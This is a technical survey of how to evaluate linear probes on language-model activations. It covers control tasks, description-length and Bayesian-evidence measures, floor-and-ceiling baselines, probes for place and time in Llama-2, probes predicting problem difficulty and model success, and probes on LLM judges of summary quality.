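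Earlier studies had found that vectors from larger language models better predict how long people take to read each word and how their brains respond. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, reproduced this trend with 25 models on three of five datasets. They then fitted the same regressions to trained and untrained versions of the Pythia models, whose vectors range from 512 to 5,120 numbers. Larger untrained models also predicted better than smaller ones, on four of the five datasets at every depth tested.

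Subtracting the untrained model's correlation from the trained model's reversed the trend. The gain from training shrank with size in all 20 combinations of dataset and depth, significantly in 14. On three datasets, the gain reached zero at a few billion parameters. The result held with R² and with ridge regression. The trained models' raw scores still mostly rose with size. The subtraction controls for depth and architecture as well as width, because each untrained model shares all three with its trained counterpart. Lin and colleagues also checked whether the scores had reached the limit set by noise in the human data, and found that nearly all of them were well below it on the two datasets where they could test this.

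Another control is to reduce every representation to the same number of principal components. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), which predicts activations from features of the input, reduced a block of 100 word features to 25 components and kept about 57% of its contribution, or 29% with 10 components. Some of that loss is lost content, because the discarded components also described the words. Matching widths this way can also remove a target that lies along a low-variance direction. To get the best prediction from each model, it makes more sense to choose the number of components on validation data. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) found that this matched or beat using the full vector.

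### Reporting uncertainty

The spread of scores over 50 random splits shows how much a score depends on which items the probe trained on, but dividing that spread by √50 gives far too small a standard error, because every split reuses the same items. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measures this problem by running its whole procedure on random features that contain no signal and counting how often the test gives a false positive. Changing only the random seed may not change the score. Jeon and colleagues note that a probe on a fixed network and a fixed split gives the same score every time, so error bars would have zero width and be meaningless.

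To estimate the uncertainty from the choice of test items, the researcher can draw perhaps 1,000 bootstrap samples of them and recalculate the score on each. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. If items come in groups, the researcher should draw whole groups. Paganelli and colleagues draw problems and keep all ten translations of each one together, because the translations are not independent tests. The probe is not refitted for each sample, so the interval leaves out the variation from the choice of training items, which repeated splits include.

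Comparisons between probes should use the same test items and report a confidence interval for the difference in scores. Suppose each probe's AUC has a standard error of 0.03, and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9 because the same items are hard for both probes. The difference then has a standard error of $0.03\sqrt{2(1 - 0.9)} \approx 0.013$, compared with 0.042 for separate test sets. A lead of 0.04 would therefore be convincing only if the probes were tested on the same items.

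A sign-flip test does something similar for paired scores. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) takes the difference between two methods for each model and layer, flips the signs at random 10,000 times, and counts how often the resulting average is as large as the real one. Flipping each sign separately treats layers as independent, which layers of the same model rarely are, so it would be safer to flip all of a model's signs together.

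To test whether a probe does better than chance, researchers shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and correcting for 21 layers raises it to about 0.2, so no layer could pass, as *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* found. The same study shows that a narrow interval is not evidence of a signal. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on 170 statements from another had an AUC of 0.91 at layer 19, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.95, but random directions in the same activations reached 0.92 often enough that the probe's score was within their normal range.

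## What a probe's score has to beat

A probe can score well on properly held-out data and still reveal nothing about the network. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using activations that do little more than identify the input. Or the answer may be easy to predict from the input itself, so a simple predictor with no access to the network would score about as well. These two problems need different baselines.

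### Control tasks

A probe can be trained to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Most words nearly always have the same label, so the probe could do well just by memorising each word's usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a probe can memorise labels in this way. They randomly assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

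Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, 0.4 dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 0.4 dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
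| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All six probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger neural-network probes can learn random labels nearly as well as real ones. Even the plain linear probe gets 71% of the random labels right. It has about a thousand inputs and 45 outputs, so it can use about 46,000 weights to memorise them.

Limiting the rank worked well for raising selectivity. A rank-10 probe reduces the activation to ten weighted sums and computes all 45 scores from those, and its accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, because the real task takes fewer examples to learn than random labels do. Dropout, which sets random inputs and hidden units to zero during training, helped the linear probe but not the neural networks. Stopping training early made little difference.

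Weight decay, the same L2 penalty as in ridge regression, could produce probes that were both accurate and selective, but only within a narrow range of strengths that was hard to guess in advance. It was most useful on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. On that task, it raised the selectivity of one neural network probe from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. For the simplest probe on the same task, dropout gave higher selectivity than weight decay (16.7 against 7.9).

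Tuning a penalty on held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee selectivity. The same words occur in the training and test sentences, so a label the probe memorised for a word is still correct on the test set, and you can't detect the memorising by comparing training and test scores.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained version of the network reached 96.3% with a selectivity of 20.6. On accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing to the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the untrained network and the first layer, so probes on them can rely more on memorised labels.

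A control task only works if its inputs recur. If every essay in a dataset gets its own random mark, no probe can predict the marks of new essays, however much it can memorise. Such random targets, like those in the AlphaZero study, can reveal leaks between training and test data, but they are little help in measuring how much of the real task the probe has learned by itself.

### Objections to random labels

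Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. The task is meant to measure only the probe, since random labels can't be in the network. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) checked this by running the same control task on the language model GPT-2 before and after resetting its weights to random values. A logistic probe's accuracy on the random labels fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and a neural network probe's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. Trained activations make words easier to identify, which makes any label attached to a word easier to learn.

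The two kinds of control can rank probes in opposite orders. Li and colleagues also tried a method that trains a prompt prefix so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label. With GPT-2's weights reset, the method was 13.1% accurate on the real task, barely better than always choosing the most common label, so the method seems to learn little by itself. But on the trained model, it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8.

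A different objection comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which recommends using the best-performing probe available, even a complex one, because it gives the closest estimate of how much information the activations contain. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between an informative representation and a capable probe. For a probe that outputs probabilities, the expected loss is

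$$\text{loss} = \text{entropy}(Y) - I(Y;H) + D$$

where $Y$ is the label, $H$ is the activation and $D$ measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The loss can be low because the activations are informative, which makes $I(Y;H)$ large, or because the probe has learned the relationship well, which makes $D$ small.

Both positions are consistent, but they apply to different questions. The best-performing probe is the best test of whether the information is present at all, though, as noted earlier, the answer is often trivial. Measuring how accessible the information is requires counting the probe's complexity against it.

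Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. That assumption fails when each word has a fixed label and the activation identifies the word, which would explain the results with GPT-2. Their experiments also support the claim only weakly, since the two criteria had rank correlations of just 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this good agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gave correlations about as low.

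### Charging the probe for its complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. If they share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, Alice can send that label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it must also be counted.

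The *online code* accounts for this indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels without using a probe. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retraining on everything sent so far after each block. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, each of which takes 1 bit to send without a probe. If 10 examples are enough to train a probe that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, each remaining label takes 0.15 bits and the total is about 24 bits. If the probe needs 50 examples to reach that level, the total is about 58 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed more data to learn the relationship.

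The *variational code* directly counts the bits needed to send the weights. Alice sends the weights only as precisely as the predictions require, and training removes units that would add more bits than they save.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a neural network probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

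| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real task | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels take a much longer code because fitting them requires a larger probe. After pruning, the probe's hidden layers had 33 and 49 units for the real labels, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed, but the code for layer 1 was always clearly shorter.

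Bayesian evidence, the averaged probability of the training labels that Immer and colleagues maximise to choose a penalty, makes a similar charge. For a ridge probe with no constant, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and weights of variance $\tau^2$, so that $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, the standard formula is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top K^{-1} y - \tfrac12 \log\det K + \text{constant}, \qquad K = \sigma^2 I + \tau^2 HH^\top$$

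where $H$ is now the table of activations. Weakening the penalty raises $\tau^2$, which improves the first term because larger weights can fit more targets. It worsens the second term, because a probe that could fit almost anything gives each possible set of targets a low probability.

Overfitting lowered the evidence for the under-penalised linear probes on German parts of speech mentioned earlier, so the problem was visible without test data. When Immer and colleagues gave each weight its own penalty, a group of weights fell to effectively zero for every representation they tried, and the penalties were strongest for random vectors.

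Immer and colleagues also choose the best probe separately for each representation before comparing them. On word-level tasks the best probe usually had a hidden layer, so a linear probe was rarely the best compromise between fit and complexity. Random vectors did not beat trained representations on any of their 28 tasks. But fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, had higher evidence than BERT for verb tense and for every word-level task in Turkish.

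### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Description length and evidence don't help if a simple feature of the input predicts the target. If long essays get high marks, a probe that reads length from the activations is simple, quick to learn and accurate, but counting words would give the same predictions.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, handles this by comparing the probe with two reference points. The researcher first declares a set of simple inputs *O*, such as the essay's length. The *floor* is the best R² that any predictor could reach from *O*, and the *ceiling* is the best R² from the full input *I*:

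$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

If the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7, an R² of 0.6 covers 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the gap between them. If the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95, the same R² covers 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%.

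The R² a probe can reach on human marks is limited to less than 1 because raters disagree. If two raters' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their marks equals the share of variance that comes from what they agree on. A correlation of 0.7 therefore limits the R² for one rater's marks to 0.7. Averaging the marks of four such raters raises the limit to about 0.90, so the same probe can get a higher R² on averaged marks without any change in the network.

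Garg tested the method on small transformers that combine the results of several studies, as in a medical meta-analysis. Each study reports an estimate of an effect and the sampling variance of that estimate. The true effect also varies between studies by an amount that the transformer has to infer. The best way to combine the studies gives each one a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\text{sampling variance} + \text{between-study variance}}$$

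and the probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The floor uses the sampling variances alone. The full input adds the estimates, whose scatter reveals the between-study variance. Since Garg generated the data, the exact floor and ceiling are known.

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Larger sampling variances | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82% |

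The new data contain less information about the target, so the ceiling on R² fell by even more than the probe's score, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The transformer still captures about the same share of the available information, so the lower score doesn't by itself indicate a worse representation. But the transformer's predictions did get worse, with squared error rising from 1.03 to about 2.1 times that of an ideal estimator that knows the between-study variance. Something other than its encoding of the target probably deteriorated, and a probe for the target wouldn't show it.

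The headroom shrinks when the ceiling falls or the floor rises. In this experiment the ceiling fell because the estimates became too noisy to reveal the hidden variance. In other cases the floor rises because the target hardly depends on anything hidden. Garg found a high floor on one dataset when probing scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The probe's R² was 0.81, but the simple inputs alone reached 0.60. On another dataset the probe's R² was only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13. The probe recovered similar shares of the headroom on the two datasets, 57% and 52%.

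*Conditional probing*, an older method, fits one probe to the simple inputs and another to the simple inputs plus the activations, and reports the gain. This is fairer to a layer that has discarded the simple inputs but computed something new. But without a ceiling, the gain can mislead in the same way as R². In the meta-analysis experiment, which used only linear predictors, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 while the combined probe still recovered 95% of the headroom.

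### Floors for published language-model probes

Garg then computed floors for several well-known results. All the scores below are accuracies.

| Target | Simple inputs | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello square: black, white or empty | Who placed each disc, ignoring flips | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello square: mine, theirs or empty | Who placed each disc, ignoring flips | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Wording | 0.49 | 0.97 |
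| Age of a chatbot's user | Wording | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender of a chatbot's user | Wording | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education of a chatbot's user | Wording | 0.97 | 0.96 |

In Othello, a player who places a disc flips any opposing discs trapped between it and another of their own. A linear probe that reads squares as black or white from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on game moves, does worse than a predictor that ignores flips. When the labels are relative to the player about to move, a linear probe closes 92% of the gap between that predictor's score and a perfect score, so the network does track flips and encodes them in relative terms.

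The truth probes also pass, because wording cues learned from one set of statements don't help on a very different set. But the result depends on which two datasets are used. Wording classifiers trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements got every answer wrong, because the cue reverses. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model was only 7% accurate on that test, so it had probably learned much the same cue.

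The user probes don't establish whether the model represents its user. Language models wrote these conversations while playing people with a given age, gender or education, so the text is full of clues to those traits. This leaves a probe almost no room to beat a baseline that uses only the text, even if the model does represent its user.

These floors are looser than those in the meta-analysis. A list of the letter sequences in a text nearly determines the text, so a predictor with unlimited knowledge would raise the floor almost to the ceiling. Garg measures how much a fairly simple predictor can learn from the wording using the probe's own training examples, and a better predictor would raise the floor. Garg also sets the ceiling to 1 because the true ceiling is unknown, which makes the share recovered look smaller.

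### Place and time in Llama-2

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the ridge probes that Gurnee and Tegmark fitted to the Llama-2 models. The probes use the residual stream at the last token to predict latitude and longitude for a place name, or a date for a person's name, a title or a news headline. The table gives R² for the layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Dataset | Examples | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
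|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

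Neural network probes raised R² by at most about 0.02 over linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have linear representations of space and time and "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also raised an objection themselves. Suppose the model's only geographic features are one for each country. A latitude probe could weight each feature by its country's latitude, and so place every town at the centre of its country. The probe would then have learned the countries' locations from its labels, while the model represented only which country each town is in.

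To test this, they held out one whole country at a time, and did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They measured *proximity error*, which is the share of items whose predicted positions are closer to an item's true position than its own prediction is. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the largest model:

| Held-out group | Error with the group in training | Error with the group held out |
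|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century of death | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade of release | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year of headline | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes did much better than guessing on countries left out of training, although the error more than doubled. They tended to put these countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorised how to convert them into degrees. They concede that features for larger regions could produce the same result, since a probe trained without Portugal is still trained on Spain. The small increases in error for dates could have a similar explanation, because the centuries or years on either side usually stay in the training data.

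Fixing a single neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. These interventions show that the neuron affects the dates the model predicts for those prompts, which a probe's score cannot show.

Garg's floor for these datasets uses only spelling, in the form of counts of letter sequences two to four characters long.

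| Dataset | Spelling floor (R²) | Headroom recovered, 7 billion | Headroom recovered, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

The spelling of place names predicts more than half the variance in world coordinates, and the probes score well above this baseline. But for New York, where many names include a borough or a number, the largest model's R² of 0.359 is within the spelling baseline's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Neither the New York scores nor the near-random performance on unseen boroughs supports Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of cities.

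### Static word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* uses static word vectors, a stronger baseline than spelling. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words it tends to appear near. The study represents each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name and word order has no effect. On the place and historical-figure datasets, ridge probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. When the study repeated the original probes on Llama-2-7B, they reached 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

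This is partly because writing differs by region. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while names of places further west are closer to words associated with American universities. A probe can combine many such associations into a rough estimate of longitude.

The same baseline also does well on targets less tied to geography. In a test of whether sentences describe pain, static vectors separated them from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models and 0.73 for a keyword baseline. Stories written to convey one of twelve emotions without naming it still contain other words associated with that emotion, and static vectors identified the emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

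### Ordering within groups

A probe can get a high R² for location almost entirely by identifying the country. Suppose one country has places at −1 and 1, and another has places at 9 and 11. The total variance is 26, of which 25 is between the countries and 1 is within them. A probe that predicts each country's mean, 0 or 10, has a mean squared error of 1, so its R² is 1 − 1/26 ≈ 0.96, even though it predicts the same position for both places in a country. A probe that ordered the places correctly within each country but couldn't tell the countries apart, predicting 4 and 6 for each pair, would have an R² of only 0.04.

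The real data are similar. *World Properties without World Models* compares each representation with a predictor that knows an item's true country or century and always predicts the average for that country or century. It also measures the correlation between predictions and targets within these groups. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude.

| Representation | R², places | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries |
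|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors (GloVe) | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The language models' higher R² comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Llama-2-7B orders places within countries better than the static vectors do, but only moderately well. None of the language models or static vectors orders people within a century well enough to be useful.

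Another result from the study is more favourable to the language models. A new probe was fitted to Llama's activations after everything that country membership could predict linearly had been removed from them. Its R² was about zero, but its correlations within countries were higher than the original probe's, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably ordered places within countries less well because its weights had to account mainly for the much larger differences between countries. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered the new correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B's activations therefore contain linearly decodable information about where places are within a country, and most of it isn't in the averaged word vectors.

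Some of the language models' advantage comes from working out which place or person a name refers to. The study tested this with vectors trained on Wikipedia, one for each article instead of each word. These reached an R² of 0.79 for coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B, and 0.80 for year of death, about the same as Llama-2-7B. Here too, R² doesn't show how much the errors differ. The article vectors' median error for coordinates was 2,448 km, compared with 1,192 km for Pythia and 758 km for Llama.

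When whole continents were held out, R² pooled over all five was negative for all the static vectors and both language models. With blocks of death years held out, it was still positive for Llama (0.19) and Pythia (0.11), but negative for all the static vectors. Holding out a continent is a much harsher test than holding out a country, because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes in its training data. Failing the continent test is therefore weak evidence that the model has no map, though it does count against the probes having found a set of global coordinates.

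### How the choice of floor changes the result

The share of the headroom that Llama-2-7B recovers for world places depends heavily on which inputs count as simple. These figures are calculated from the results above, using a ceiling of 1 and averaging the scores for latitude and longitude. The test sets differ slightly between rows.

| Simple input | Floor (R²) | Llama-2-7B (R²) | Headroom recovered |
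|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's word vectors | 0.50 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Spelling of the name | 0.61 | 0.88 | 70% |
| Vector of the place's Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.90 | 50% |
| The place's true country | 0.97 | 0.88 | Below the floor |

Each baseline tests a different claim. The comparisons in the first two rows support the claim that the model adds knowledge about the place that a simple predictor can't learn from its name. The article vectors are a much more generous baseline, because the right article is already chosen and the vectors reflect its links to other articles, while the model has to identify the place from its name. The true country isn't part of the input, so it is a fair baseline only for the claim that the model represents location more finely than by country. R² is a poor measure for that claim, and the correlations within countries are better evidence. They suggest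 an imprecise map with some local detail.

A researcher who chooses the floor after seeing the probe's score could pick whichever one supports the conclusion they want. Garg recommends declaring in advance which simple inputs the floor will use and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors, each using the previous one's inputs plus more.

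## Reading difficulty, correctness and quality from language models

Linear probes predict how hard people find a problem more accurately than how often a language model will solve it. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on the same contest problems, using activations recorded before the model wrote anything. Other studies have probed for the quality of summaries, essays and chatbot responses, and for how well a partly trained model will do on benchmarks. In several of them, the probe's scores are closer to the raters' scores than the model's own stated ratings are. Either the stated ratings leave out information that the activations contain, or the probe has learned the raters' habits from its labels.

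### Difficulty and success before an answer

Lugoloobi and colleagues took residual-stream activations at the fixed tokens that a chat model's template adds after the user's question. They fitted ridge probes with penalties from 0.001 to 10,000. For the contest problems, they had 640 examples for training, 160 for validation and 2,975 for testing.

The main baseline is a ridge regression on word counts that give more weight to rarer words (TF-IDF). The table shows Spearman correlations on the test problems. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons before answering.

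| Target | Predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty | Word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate | Linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate | Word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

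Probes score much higher on human difficulty than on the model's success rate, but a problem's wording alone is enough to get most of the human difficulty score. Compared with wording alone, activations raise the correlation by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success rate. A problem's length has a correlation of only 0.15 with human difficulty, so length alone would have been a weak baseline.

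The success probe captures more than human difficulty. As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45, and at every reasoning setting the probe predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. But the activations may describe only the problem, and the probe may have learned from its labels which kinds of problem GPT-OSS tends to fail. Training a probe to predict GPT-OSS's success from a different model's activations would help to test this. If that probe did equally well, the original result could be explained without GPT-OSS's activations containing anything about its own chances of success.

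Wording predicts even more on programming problems. Probes on two Qwen coding models reached AUCs of 0.90 and 0.91 when predicting whether any of five attempts passed the tests, but word counts alone reached about 0.85.

### Why more reasoning weakens the signal

Lugoloobi and colleagues also probed for whether a majority vote over five attempts would be right. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort. The three benchmarks behind that average behave very differently:

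| Benchmark | Test questions | Linear, low | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Neural network, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

On MATH, the largest benchmark, the signal didn't weaken. Much of the fall in the average comes from AIME, a set of 30 competition questions. At high effort the model failed only two of them, so the AUC depends on 56 pairs of one failure and one success. The linear probe ranked 21 of these pairs correctly and the neural network probe about 48. Failures on two other questions could easily have reversed that result.

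The neural network probe's higher average, mentioned earlier as a possible sign of nonlinear encoding, also comes entirely from AIME. It did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, and much worse at predicting success rates. These results provide little evidence that nonlinear probes recover the lost signal.

The falling correlation with the success rate, from 0.58 to 0.40, has a partly statistical explanation. Suppose a model always solves a share *p* of the problems and always fails the rest. All the solved problems then tie with one another, and so do all the failed ones. Even a probe that ranks every solved problem above every failed one gets a Spearman correlation of only

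$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

On the contest problems, GPT-OSS's majority vote was right 60% of the time at low effort and 84% at high effort, which would put the limits at 0.85 and 0.64. Real success rates over five attempts take six values instead of two, so ties matter less than these limits imply, but they should still account for some of the fall. The word-count baseline, which doesn't use the network, fell from 0.42 to 0.25.

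Ties can't explain everything, because the AUC on the same contest problems also fell, from 0.79 to 0.69. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes the model's chance of success harder to read with a linear probe. They note that the model reasons for longer on problems people find hard, even when it can solve them. However, longer reasoning also went with lower success, so this pattern doesn't separate what is hard for people from what is hard for the model. A simpler explanation is that the result depends more on what happens during the reasoning, after the probe has been applied. Once a model solves most problems, many of its remaining failures may come from chance errors in the reasoning, which no earlier activation could predict.

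### Sending each question to a suitable model

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the success probes to choose among five options: two models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings. For each question *x*, they picked the option with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \beta\,\hat{c}_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the predicted chance that option *i* succeeds, $\hat{c}_i$ is its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much cost matters.

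| Method on MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, β = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, β = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Perfect knowledge of success | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The 70% saving mentioned earlier is relative to always using high effort, but on this benchmark always using medium effort saves 71% without any probe and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. Compared with medium effort, the router gets about 35 more of the 5,000 questions right and costs 7% more. The result with β = 0 is better evidence for the probes, because there the router is more accurate than always using any one option and costs a third less than high effort.

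On GSM8K, the router matched the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone (94.5%) at a slightly higher cost. On AIME, which had only 30 questions, it matched the accuracy of high effort at a 37% lower cost. Lugoloobi and colleagues found these matches by trying many values of β on the test questions, but anyone using the router would have to choose β in advance.

### Summary quality in LLM judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge: they give it a text and a rubric and ask for a mark. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) probed two such judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. The judges marked 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. The probes were trained to predict the median mark from three experts.

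Haldar and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the judge gives its mark. They used layer 53 in both models, out of 62 in Gemma and 64 in Qwen. They fitted ordinal logistic regression, which is designed for ordered categories, to 1,280 summaries with an L2 penalty fixed at 10, and tested it on 320. One probe used the full activation, which has 5,376 numbers in Gemma and 5,120 in Qwen. Another used a few dozen SAE features that were active unusually often on either high-rated or low-rated summaries.

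The judge's stated score is the average of the marks from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each mark and rounded to a whole number. For a fairer comparison, Haldar and colleagues also fitted an ordinal regression from those five probabilities to the experts' marks. The table shows agreement with the expert median, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge and criterion | Stated score | Refitted probabilities | Full activation | SAE features (number) |
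|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, coherence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.68 (74) |
| Gemma, consistency | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 (87) |
| Gemma, fluency | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.56 (42) |
| Gemma, relevance | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.54 (79) |
| Qwen, coherence | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.68 (57) |
| Qwen, consistency | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 (75) |
| Qwen, fluency | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.60 (60) |
| Qwen, relevance | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.59 (44) |

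The probes on SAE features beat the stated score in seven of the eight cases, although both leads on relevance are within two standard errors. The exception is Gemma on consistency. Only 125 of the 1,280 training summaries had a low expert mark for consistency, so the probe had few bad examples to learn from.

Alpha for fluency was negative mostly because the judges gave lower marks than the experts, not because they preferred badly written summaries. The experts' median mark was 5 for 86% of summaries, and Gemma gave the same mark as the experts for only 13%. Before rounding, both judges' scores had a weak positive rank correlation with the experts' marks. The rubric penalises capitalisation and formatting errors, and the benchmark's summaries are all in lower case, which may explain some of the low marks.

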